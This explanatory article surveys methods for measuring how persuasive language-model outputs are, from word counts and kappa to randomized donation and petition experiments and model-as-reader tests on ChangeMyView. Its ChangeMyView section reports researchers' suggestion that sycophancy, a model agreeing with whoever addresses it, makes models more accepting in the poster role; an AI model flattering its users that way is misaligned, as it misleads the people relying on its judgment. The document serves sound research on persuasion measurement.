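# Measuring the persuasiveness of language model outputs and their effect on human behaviour

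## What it means to measure persuasion

Persuasion is the use of communication to influence what a person believes or does. Researchers have studied it for many decades, and until recently the persuaders were people. Some are now language models, which are computer programs trained on large amounts of text, often hundreds of billions of words, to predict how a text continues. A chatbot produces its replies by using a language model to continue the text of an instruction and the conversation so far.

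Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, survey experiments on persuasion by language models in politics, public health, online shopping and charitable giving. They define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. The word "intentional" makes this definition hard to apply because, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, researchers disagree about whether a language model can have intentions. A definition based only on the effect on the person is easier to apply. The word "attempt" is also a problem because it includes appeals that have no effect on anyone, and much published research examines the attempt without measuring its effect.

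Jones and Bergen limit persuasion to influence that works through a person's own thinking and deciding, and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Manipulation is a narrower notion, roughly influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, though its exact definition is disputed.

### Four things to measure

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers. People in a paid online study who had earned a £1 bonus talked with the chatbot for about ten minutes about the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of the bonus. There are at least four ways to measure how persuasive the chatbot was.

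One way to measure persuasion is to look for persuasive language, which is wording that reads as an attempt to influence, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers can score it from the transcript alone. The simplest tools count words. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) built donation chatbots with different personalities and checked their output with LIWC, a program that counts how often a text uses words from fixed categories such as positive tone or first-person pronouns.

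One can ask readers how convincing they found the message. This is perceived persuasiveness, and it usually comes from a short questionnaire. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals in the form of social media posts and had them rate three statements from 1 to 7: that the post made them want to donate, that its message was convincing, and that it gave a compelling reason to consider donating. The average of the three is the score. (The statement about wanting to donate is arguably about the reader's intentions more than about the message, so even a standard questionnaire blurs the line a little.)

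Attitude change is the shift that a message causes in a person's stated opinion. In the political opinion studies that accompany their donation experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation about it.

The final measure is the behavioural outcome, something the participant does, such as the number of pennies given in the £1 example. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used real petitions. Participants who said they were willing to sign counted as having signed only if they then went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed the button. Many other studies measure only stated willingness, which is easier to collect but predicts behaviour less well.

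A message can do well on one of these and badly on another. Noels and colleagues warn that readers may rate a message as very persuasive without changing their opinion. Feelings can also change without a matching change in actions. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports that letters written by a model in the voice of someone living in 2050 raised American parents' concern for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations. Genç and colleagues saw a hint of the opposite pattern. People found their pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and competent than the optimistic ones, yet tended to give them slightly more. This is weak evidence, because the difference was small and at the edge of statistical significance, and the money was virtual.

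The petition experiments provide firmer evidence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies for the model. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for the best strategy.

The measures are still related. In the two experiments by Caffier and colleagues, perceived persuasiveness correlated with the amount given at .34 and .38, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), reports a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. These correlations are moderate, and they are easy to over-read, because a correlation across readers doesn't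 show whether ratings pick out the better message. Testing that requires comparing messages. Suppose that people who like charities rate every appeal 6 out of 7 and give 8 cents, while people who don't like them rate every appeal 3 and give 1 cent. Ratings and gifts then correlate perfectly, but the ratings don't help in choosing between two appeals.

*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies and reports that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This appears to conflict with the petition result, and it is an open question which of the two is the better guide to conversations with a language model.

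### The randomized experiment

Measuring an effect on attitudes or behaviour, unlike measuring wording or ratings, requires a comparison with something nobody can observe: what the same person would have thought or done without the conversation. A randomized experiment compares groups instead. Researchers randomly assign each participant either to receive the persuasive message or to join a control group that does not. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, generosity, mood and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. The treatment effect is the average outcome among people who received the message minus the average outcome in the control group.

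In the charity example, with invented numbers, a thousand people chat with a bot that asks for money, and another thousand chat with a bot about houseplants. Everyone rates the charity from 0 to 100 before and after chatting.

| | Charity chat | Houseplant chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating before | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating after | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| Share who give something | 45% | 35% | 10 |

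Average opinion in the charity group rose 12 points, from 50 to 62, but it also rose 7 points in the houseplant group, which nobody tried to persuade of anything. The treatment effect is therefore 5 points, less than half of the charity group's rise. People may have answered differently the second time because the first question set them thinking, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. If the researchers had recruited only people with low ratings, some of those ratings would have been low by chance and would probably be higher the second time anyway.

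A before-and-after comparison can also miss a real effect. If a scandal about the charity broke during the study, opinion of it might fall by 5 points in the control group but hold steady among people who talked to the bot. The bot would then have had an effect of 5 points, but comparing its users' opinions before and after would show no change.

The percentage of people who agree with a claim after reading a message does not by itself measure persuasion, because some of them would have agreed without it. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which 47% of people agreed with a claim after reading a propaganda article that argued for it. About 24% agreed in the group that read no article, so the article accounts for about 23 percentage points, or about half of the agreement.

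What the control group does matters as much as having one. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had theirs talk with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics, so that both groups spent several minutes chatting but only one was exposed to persuasion. Powdthavee and colleagues gave theirs a factual report on the same climate scenarios. Their null result therefore means that the letters did no detectably better than the report, not that they had no effect.

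Randomization also keeps groups comparable only if they stay intact. Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the parents who had opened both climate scenarios, which left 659 in the report group and 480 in the group whose letter came from their own imagined child. If different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, the remaining groups are no longer quite alike. In the petition experiments, between 3% and 4% of participants dropped out after assignment, so dropout could bias those results much less.

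### Units, uncertainty and plans

Percentage points (pp) measure the difference between two percentages. In the invented example, giving rises from 35% to 45%, an increase of 10 pp. This is also a 29% increase relative to the starting 35%, and the larger number tends to be the one that appears in headlines.

Studies in this literature use percentage points (pp) for different quantities. The petition experiments measure the share of people who sign. The £1 experiment measures the share of the bonus that people give, so 1 pp is one extra penny per person on average. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also use percentage points for points of agreement on their 0-to-100 opinion scale. An effect of 10 pp on one of these measures is therefore not equivalent to an effect of 10 pp on another.

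To compare outcomes on different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If ratings in the invented study have an SD of 25, the 5-point effect is 0.2 SD. A yes-or-no outcome also has an SD. When 35% of people give, it is about 48 pp, so the 10 pp rise in giving is 0.21 SD. Relative to the spread of answers, the two effects are nearly the same size. Standardized effects are harder to interpret, though, because few people have a feel for what a fifth of an SD amounts to in pounds or votes.

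Any experiment samples a limited number of people, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different answer. The 95% confidence interval expresses this. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the rise in giving, the margin on either side is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043,

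or 4.3 pp, and the interval runs from 5.7 to 14.3 pp. With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the same percentages would give an interval from −3.5 to 23.5 pp. That includes zero, so the smaller study could not rule out that the bot had no effect, or even put a few people off.

In the real £1 experiment, people who had talked with the model gave 21.3 pp more of their bonus than the control group, with an interval from 16.6 to 26.0. The effect is clearly above zero, and its size is known to within about five pence. The letters from an imagined child raised the share of parents who donated by an estimated 4 pp, but with an interval from −2 to 10. The right description of this result is "no detectable effect" rather than "no effect", because the data are consistent with a rise of several points.

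A last safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers lodge a dated plan before collecting data. The plan states what they will measure, how many people they will recruit and which analyses they will run. Without one, researchers can easily measure six outcomes, find an effect on one and write the paper about that one. In the first petition experiment, the comparison between effects on opinion and effects on signing was exploratory, meaning that it was not in the plan. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues then included it in the plan for the second experiment, which had new participants, and again found no correlation, so the second result deserves more weight than the first. A preregistered design can still be flawed, as when Powdthavee and colleagues preregistered the rule that left their groups unequal.

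### Model judges and kappa

Scoring the wording of transcripts requires reading them, and human raters are slow and expensive. Many researchers now use a model judge instead, which is a language model instructed to grade or label text. The instructions can be simple. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), the model receives an online post and a challenger's reply, and must return true or false for each of the classical modes of persuasion: logos (appeal to argument), pathos (appeal to emotion) and ethos (appeal to the speaker's character). A model judge differs from a simulated reader, which is a language model that plays a person and reports whether it has been persuaded.

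Whether the rater is a person or a program, the obvious check is to have a second one label the same texts and see how often the two agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two raters who labelled at random would agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Suppose a person and a model judge each label 100 appeals as emotional or not, and they agree on 84. If each calls half of the appeals emotional, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68, which most researchers would accept. If nearly all the appeals are emotional and each rater labels 90 of them that way, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82)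 / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. In this second case, each rater labels 10 appeals unemotional, but they agree on only 2 of them, when chance alone would produce 1.

Genç and colleagues tested whether people recognized the personality each chatbot was supposed to project, and they report both the percentage of correct answers and kappa. For optimism versus pessimism, 88.6% of answers were correct and kappa was 0.78. For an authoritative versus a submissive manner, 59.1% were correct and kappa was 0.26. By the conventional bands they cite, the first kappa is satisfactory (0.61 to 0.80) and the second only fair (0.21 to 0.40), though such bands are rules of thumb and people draw them in different places.

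Researchers also use kappa to see whether a model agrees with itself. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* repeats its main test, in which models give first-person verdicts on replies, three times with eight models. A version of kappa for more than two sets of labels was between 0.74 and 0.90 for seven of the models and 0.44 for the eighth. High figures here mean only that a model's verdicts are repeatable. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a reliable judge can still have a consistent bias, for instance towards longer answers. Such a judge would favour the longer answer on every run and agree with itself almost perfectly, even when people find the shorter one more convincing.

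## Scoring how persuasive a text's language is

Methods for scoring persuasive language from the text alone range from counting words to training a model on thousands of human comparisons. Their scores look similar but measure different things.

### Counting words

The word-counting program LIWC has more than 100 word lists, and for most of them it reports the percentage of a text's words that appear on the list. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words, which scores 5.0%. There is no threshold above which a text counts as emotional, let alone persuasive. LIWC reports four summary measures (analytical thinking, clout, authenticity and emotional tone) as percentiles from 1 to 99 instead, so a clout score of 80 does not mean that 80% of the words express confidence.

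Here is an invented charity appeal of 36 words:

> Every child deserves a happy, safe start in life. Your kind gift today will bring hope to a family that has lost everything. Please give what you can, and help us to keep these children safe.

Suppose the positive-word list contains "happy", "safe", "kind" and "hope". The appeal has five matches, because "safe" occurs twice, so it scores 5/36, or 13.9%. Replacing "happy" with "decent" lowers the score by almost 3 points, to 11.1%. Because one word can change the score this much, LIWC's developers advise some scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words. The model-written appeals in the experiments by Caffier and colleagues averaged about 36 words. Their finding that these appeals used more positive and more moral words than human ones therefore rests on averages over many texts.

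Word lists also ignore context. "Mad" is on LIWC's anger list, although a man who is "mad for her" isn't angry. LIWC's developers argue that such errors matter little in longer texts, because a happy writer will normally use several happy words and few angry ones. This is reasonable for occasional double meanings, but it doesn't help much with negation. On the short list above, "No child here is happy or safe" would score as 29% positive.

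Counting words is most useful when the question is about vocabulary. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) used LIWC to compare the output of twelve models told to persuade either rationally or emotionally. The emotional instruction produced more emotion words, more references to sadness and the most words expressing certainty.

Readability formulas count too, but they count syllables and sentence lengths. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

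grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The invented appeal has 12 words per sentence and about 1.25 syllables per word, which gives a grade of 3.8. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that the texts of two models that out-persuaded people were harder to read than the human texts. The difficulty may have signalled expertise, or it may have been incidental, since the models differed from the human persuaders in other ways. In the first study, for example, the model's conversations ran about 620 words longer.

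A more ambitious use of word lists comes from Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*. They sorted 55 features of a text, such as causal connectives, numbers, hedges and signs of urgency, under 15 headings, and grouped the headings into logos, ethos and pathos. The score for most features is

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r),

where r is the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches per 100 words give 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so adding a ninth "because" makes almost no difference. The score for a heading is the average of its features. In blind comparisons, people agreed with the index 86% of the time about which of two texts showed more of a given quality.

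Gong and colleagues then tested whether the 55 features could predict success on four sets of English arguments, each with its own definition of success.

| What counts as success | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| People judged the argument the more convincing of two | 77.5% |
| The argument had the higher quality rating of two | 59.0% |
| The author of a forum post credited the reply with changing their view | 58.5% |
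| A reader's stated opinion moved by more than one point | 53.3% |

Guessing would be right about half the time on the first three. On the last, only about a third of cases were successes, so always answering "no" would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the index was. The features are therefore fairly useful for predicting which argument people call convincing, but of very little use for predicting whether an opinion will change. Some of this drop probably occurs because opinion change depends heavily on the reader and what they already believe, which no measure of the text alone can capture, however good its features are.

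### Persuasive-Pairs

Word lists require someone to decide in advance which words matter. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) relies on readers' intuition instead. Its definition of persuasive language includes failed attempts to persuade and emphasises style and rhetorical devices.

The Persuasive-Pairs dataset contains 2,697 pairs of short English texts. One text in each pair comes from an existing source: news containing propaganda techniques, clickbait, online debates, conversations about donating to charity, or American presidential debates. The other is a rewrite by GPT-4, LLaMA3 or Mixtral. Half of the rewrites were meant to be more persuasive than the original and half less persuasive, all at a similar length. Three people with degrees in the arts or humanities then chose which text in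 each pair used more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. They could not rate a pair as equal.

Each rating becomes a number from −3 to 3, excluding zero, and the pair's score is the average. If all three raters prefer the original, one moderately and two heavily, the score is (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.67. If one rater heavily prefers the original and the other two prefer the rewrite, one moderately and one marginally, the score is (3 − 2 − 1)/3 = 0. A score near zero can therefore mean that the texts hardly differ or that the raters disagreed sharply. Overall agreement was decent, at 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle several raters and an ordered scale.

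Pauli and colleagues used these ratings to train a scoring model, a version of the language model DeBERTa that takes two texts and outputs a number. They trained it on each pair in both orders, so that swapping the texts should only flip the number's sign. To test it, they divided the data into ten parts and predicted the scores in each part with a model trained on the other nine. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The difference in length alone gave 0.388, so the model had learned much more than a preference for longer text. It tended to underestimate the most extreme differences.

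They also left out each source in turn, training the scorer on the other four and testing it on the one left out. The scorer still did well, which suggests that people recognize something common to clickbait, debates and charity appeals. However, each left-out source was a new domain only in a limited sense, since every test still used short English texts paired with model rewrites. The score is also relative to the original text, so a rewrite that scores 2 points above a dull original may be less persuasive in style than one that scores 1 point above a lively original.

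The scorer made it possible to compare five models on 200 new texts. All five could make a text's wording more or less persuasive on request. When asked only to paraphrase, they all tended to make it less persuasive. Human raters confirmed this for LLaMA3, scoring the originals 1.13 points higher on average than its paraphrases. But the originals came from sources rich in persuasive language, so a paraphrase had more room to lower the score than to raise it. The result therefore doesn't show that models write neutrally by default.

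Changing the model's role could reverse the effect. When LLaMA3 was given the role of a tabloid magazine journalist, its typical paraphrase scored as more persuasive than the original, even though it was still asked only to paraphrase. The role of a scientific magazine journalist produced much less persuasive wording. Among the right-wing politician roles, more extreme ones scored higher.

Those models are now several generations old. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), trained annotators judged that 97.7% of 400 model-written texts met the criteria for persuasion, so producing persuasive wording on request is no longer much of a test. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* applied the Persuasive-Pairs scorer to fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking was almost identical when the models rewrote some of the texts a second time (correlation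 0.99), and it barely changed after correcting for the length of the rewrites (0.93).

So the scorer measures something stable, but it is less clear how much of that is specific to persuasion. The ranking correlated at 0.58 with the models' general capability, measured by one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. The same study ran eight other automatic methods, with tasks such as talking a simulated person into eating less meat. Across the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25, so a model's rank for persuasive rewriting is weak evidence of how it would rank on another persuasion task.

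### From comparisons to a ranking

Raters can judge which of two texts is more persuasive more easily than they can score each out of ten, because they don't have to agree on what a 7 means. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that scores derived from such comparisons are more reliable than experts' direct ratings, but notes that studies often don't test both methods on the same material.

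The usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each text a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Suppose 30 people compare each pair of three charity appeals, A, B and C. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because the formula then gives A a 4/6 chance of beating B (20 out of 30), B a 2/3 chance of beating C (20 out of 30), and A a 4/5 chance of beating C (24 out of 30). Real results usually don't fit exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

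Only the ratios between the strengths matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well, and all three appeals could be unpersuasive. Even if nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would still imply a 4/5 chance that a person would prefer A. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons people need to make, but it assumes that all the texts lie on a single scale. If most people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths could reproduce their choices.

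Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same idea on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

Doubling a text's strength adds about 120 Elo points. If B is twice as strong as C, A is twice as strong as B, and C has a rating of 1,000, then B has a rating of about 1,120 and A about 1,241. A text rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of winning a comparison between them.

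What a ranking measures depends on the question the judge is given. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) had a model write abstracts in different personas from the same content, then asked a model judge which made the stronger or more sensational claims. Because the content is the same, the resulting Bradley–Terry scores measure rhetorical strength, not the quality of the work. The order in which texts are shown can also affect the judge's choice. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models asked to pick the more persuasive of two messages tended to choose the second regardless of content, and their accuracy was close to chance. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this bias but does not make the models better at judging persuasiveness.

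### Likes as a measure of persuasion

Likes depend on how many people see a post and what they think of its author, so comparing raw counts across accounts mostly measures fame. For example, a film star who posts "Good morning" may get more likes than a small charity's best appeal.

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this effect by comparing tweets from the same account. They searched 180 million tweets by company accounts for pairs that the same account had posted within 45 days of each other, with similar meanings but clearly different numbers of likes. Most of the roughly 1.57 million pairs in the resulting dataset are of this kind. They used the dataset to build PersuasionBench, a set of test tasks, and PersuasionArena, in which models compete for Elo ratings.

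One task is to predict which of two similar tweets got more likes. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 57%, or 62% after seeing ten examples. A much smaller model, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored no better than chance before training on the tweets and 81% afterwards. It also scored 77% for companies absent from its training data and 78% for tweets from a later period. The 2024 models' scores are now out of date, but the gain from training remains relevant because it shows that wording carries information about likes and that a small model can learn to use it.

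Another task is to rewrite the less popular tweet so that it would get more likes. Singh and colleagues did not post the rewrites, but used a model judge they call the Oracle to estimate which version would do better. On average, the original unpopular tweets had an Elo rating of 979 and the popular ones 1,357. The small model's rewrites rated 877 before training, below the original unpopular tweets, and 1,293 afterwards. GPT-4o's rewrites rated 1,251, which gives the trained model's rewrites a 56% chance of being judged better than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o did better at adapting a tweet for a different account's audience.

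The rewriting result is weaker evidence than the prediction result. The Oracle was a 13-billion-parameter model that Singh and colleagues trained by the same method as the model it scored, on the same data plus the test set, so the two could easily share biases that real readers don't have. Even with the test tweets in its training data, the Oracle picked the more popular tweet only 81% to 82% of the time, barely more often than the model it scored. Singh and colleagues report that the scored model's skill carried over to other material, including predicting how people reacted to model-written captions and arguments. This supports its ability to predict reactions, but doesn't show that its rewritten tweets would have won more likes.

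Pairing tweets from the same account controls for differences between accounts, such as a film star's fame, but other factors can still affect likes. A famous person may have shared only one of the tweets, or a news event may have made one more topical. Growth in the account's followers is a less likely explanation, since Singh and colleagues found no significant relation between the time between two tweets and the difference in their likes.

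The larger difficulty is that a like may not indicate persuasion. People can like a kitten photo from an animal shelter without changing their opinion of the shelter or giving it anything, and many of those who like a post presumably agreed with it already. Engagement is behaviour, unlike a rating of style, but it is often not the behaviour the persuader wants.

### Plain facts and overblown advertisements

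Suppose a charity appeal reads, in full, "A mosquito net costs £4. It protects two people for three years. We delivered 60,000 last year." It contains no emotional words, and most readers would probably call almost any livelier version more persuasive in style, but it might still convince many donors. The petition experiments found that facts were among the best means of changing opinions, which suggests that such cases aren't rare. The Persuasion Index would at least credit the appeal's numbers as evidence, but it can't check whether they are true. Pauli and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of strength, since they distinguish persuasive language from convincing, which works through evidence and reasoning.

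An advertisement for "the most life-changing kettle in human history" is the opposite case. It would score high on style but might not sell any kettles. The high score is correct because the advertisement is full of persuasive language as defined here, but it would be a mistake to infer sales from it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people saw a model's predictions about whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation written in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or one of "propaganda and logical fallacies". An explanation in the last style described a woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The researchers used the Persuasive-Pairs scorer,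 among other tools, to check that the styles differed.

The preregistered hypothesis was that people would follow the model more often as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed it most often with the neutral explanation, the only one that raised reliance significantly above the level for the prediction alone. Reliance appeared to fall back with the propaganda style. Making the wording score higher brought no detectable gain in influence, but the experiment did not establish that the overblown explanations did worse than the neutral ones. The result also may not apply to skilful rhetoric, because the instruction asked for fallacies.

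## Using a language model in place of the human reader

Unlike a word count, a language model can process a whole appeal, including its argument. Researchers could use a model as a judge, which grades the message, or as a simulated reader, which simulates the person receiving it. Either could let them test thousands of messages without recruiting anyone, but only if its output tracks which messages persuade real people. Studies have found anything from very poor to very good agreement between models and people, mostly because the studies compare different things.

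### The ChangeMyView comparison

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes their mind responds to the successful reply with a delta (Δ). *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses deltas to test eight models. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had earned a delta without further back-and-forth and one randomly chosen reply to the same post that had not earned one. The models judged one reply at a time. The researchers told them to act as the author of the post and asked whether the reply had totally or substantially changed their view.

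Agreement with the real posters was slight. Kappa ran from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the 6,032 replies had succeeded, so a model answering at random would agree with the posters half the time, however often it said yes. GPT-5.5 disagreed with them on 41.1% of replies and agreed on 58.9%, which gives

kappa = (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178.

On 100 replies, that is about nine more correct answers than a coin would give.

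The models' total error rates were all between 41.1% and 46.1%, but they made different kinds of error. Four models were receptive, mostly erring by accepting replies that had not persuaded the poster. Three were resistant, mostly erring by rejecting replies that had. One made both errors about equally often. When exactly half of the replies succeeded, kappa equals the share of successful replies a model accepts minus the share of unsuccessful ones it accepts, so the published error rates convert to kappa as follows.

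| Model and role | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the poster | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 24% | 17% | 0.06 |

The last row comes from a second version of the test, in which each model had to predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models were resistant in this role. Gemini gave the same answer in both roles only 41% of the time, so how easily persuaded it appears depends heavily on a few words of instruction. The researchers suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it, makes a model more accepting when it plays the poster.

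The models agreed with one another more than with people. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, and even the lowest value was higher than any model's kappa with the posters. A panel of models would therefore tend to repeat shared mistakes rather than cancel them out.

Some of those mistakes arise because models weigh the text differently from people. Long replies and replies with links did better with both, but the clearest difference was in how they responded to novelty. Replies that shared fewer words with the original post were more likely to persuade people (odds ratio 1.15, where a value above 1 means better odds of success) and less likely to persuade models (0.91). Definite words such as "certainly" helped slightly with people (1.07) but made no detectable difference to models. Replies that used words such as "we" and "our" were less likely to persuade models (0.90),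 but these words made no detectable difference to people. Models were also easier to persuade when the original post used "I" and "my" a lot, which was unrelated to whether the real poster was persuaded.

The study also describes models as more responsive than people to formatting such as bullet points, but the evidence for this is thin. The odds ratios were 1.06 for people and 1.05 for models. Only the models' ratio was statistically significant, probably because that analysis pools the verdicts of eight models, giving it eight times as much data.

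Purely emotional replies had persuaded 42% of posters in this sample, while models accepted 24% of these replies on average. The gap is large, but only about 60 replies were purely emotional, so the 42% figure could easily be 12 points too high or too low. Models gave more weight than people did to combinations that included an appeal to credibility. The type of claim in the post (fact, value or policy) had no measurable effect on agreement.

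Another model, GPT-5.1, had labelled the replies as logical, emotional or credibility-based. Its agreement with two human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.57 and 0.74, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.66. Models therefore seem much better at identifying a rhetorical strategy than at predicting whether it worked.

### How far to trust the deltas

A delta is good evidence that a reply changed someone's mind, because that person awarded it in public, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the reply was unpersuasive. The poster may never have read it, or may have read it only after someone else had made the same point. Some replies in the unsuccessful group may also have persuaded the poster after further discussion.

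Suppose a fifth of the unmarked replies would have persuaded the poster had the poster read them. A perfect judge would accept those and all the successful ones, so its measured kappa would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. About 82% of the unmarked replies would have to be persuasive for a perfect judge to score only 0.178, which is hard to believe of replies picked at random. Unread replies probably lower the kappas somewhat, but they can't explain most of the gap.

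A delta also doesn't show whether a poster abandoned their view, modified it or merely conceded a good point, a distinction drawn in *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026). A model and a poster could have the same reaction to a reply but apply different thresholds for awarding a delta.

The results may also overstate how well the models perform, because the corpus has been public since 2016 and their training data may include these discussions and their deltas. The study doesn't test for this. Agreement on new posts could be even lower.

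Freeborn and colleagues got similarly weak results when they asked for forecasts. They cut ChangeMyView discussions off partway and had two Llama 3.1 models estimate the probability that the poster would eventually award a delta. They scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none), so lower is better. The larger model scored 0.312, or 0.238 after they rescaled its forecasts using a small amount of data. Ignoring the conversation and always forecasting the overall success rate would score about 0.231. Adding labels for rhetorical strategies improved the predictions, so the conversations contained useful information missing from the models' forecasts.

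The ChangeMyView comparison can't show whether people are better at this than models, because nobody asked people to guess which replies had earned a delta. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest substitute, using debates from debate.org, where voters had recorded their opinions. GPT-4 was given a debate and a description of a voter, and had to predict whether the voter would end up for, against or undecided. It was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for paid crowdworkers and 33.3% for guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, GPT-4 scores 0.17 and the crowdworkers 0.10, in the same range as the ChangeMyView kappas.

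The tasks differ, since a voter's final opinion may be the one they started with, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the result suggests that one stranger's reaction to an argument is hard for anyone to predict. This is a fair defence of the models' ability, but it doesn't justify using them in place of human readers, because if a person's guess about a poster's reaction is nearly worthless, so is a model's guess of the same quality.

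### Studies that report good agreement

Average reactions should be easier to predict than individual ones, because personal quirks partly cancel out. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes arguments by choosing a structure and a subtopic at each step, then uses model judges to compare the results. To check one judge, GPT-5-mini, they had 288 people each read ten pairs of arguments and choose one argument from each pair. The pairs came from a set of 50, and all the arguments supported banning single-use plastics. The judge agreed with the majority choice 72% of the time, while two individual people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

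The gap between these figures makes the judge look better than it was, because a majority's preference varies less than one person's. If a share p of people prefer the more popular argument, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.56 when p is about 0.67, so a typical participant would have sided with the majority roughly 67% of the time. On 50 pairs, the difference between 67% and 72% could easily be chance. Bamberger and colleagues also ran a formal test that leaves out one person at a time, and in 84% of cases the judge matched the remaining people at least as well as the missing person did. This is decent evidence that GPT-5-mini can stand in for one reader in judging which of two arguments people prefer, at least on this topic. But this preference is a form of perceived persuasiveness, and people can prefer an argument without changing their opinion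 about the ban.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In this benchmark, models try to persuade simulated people with detailed personalities, and a model judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, scores the persuasive effect of each conversation from 1 to 9. The researchers checked the judge on real ChangeMyView conversations and report a ROC-AUC of 96.0. This is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen successful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50. GPT-5.5's yes-or-no verdicts in the ChangeMyView comparison score 58.9 on the same measure.

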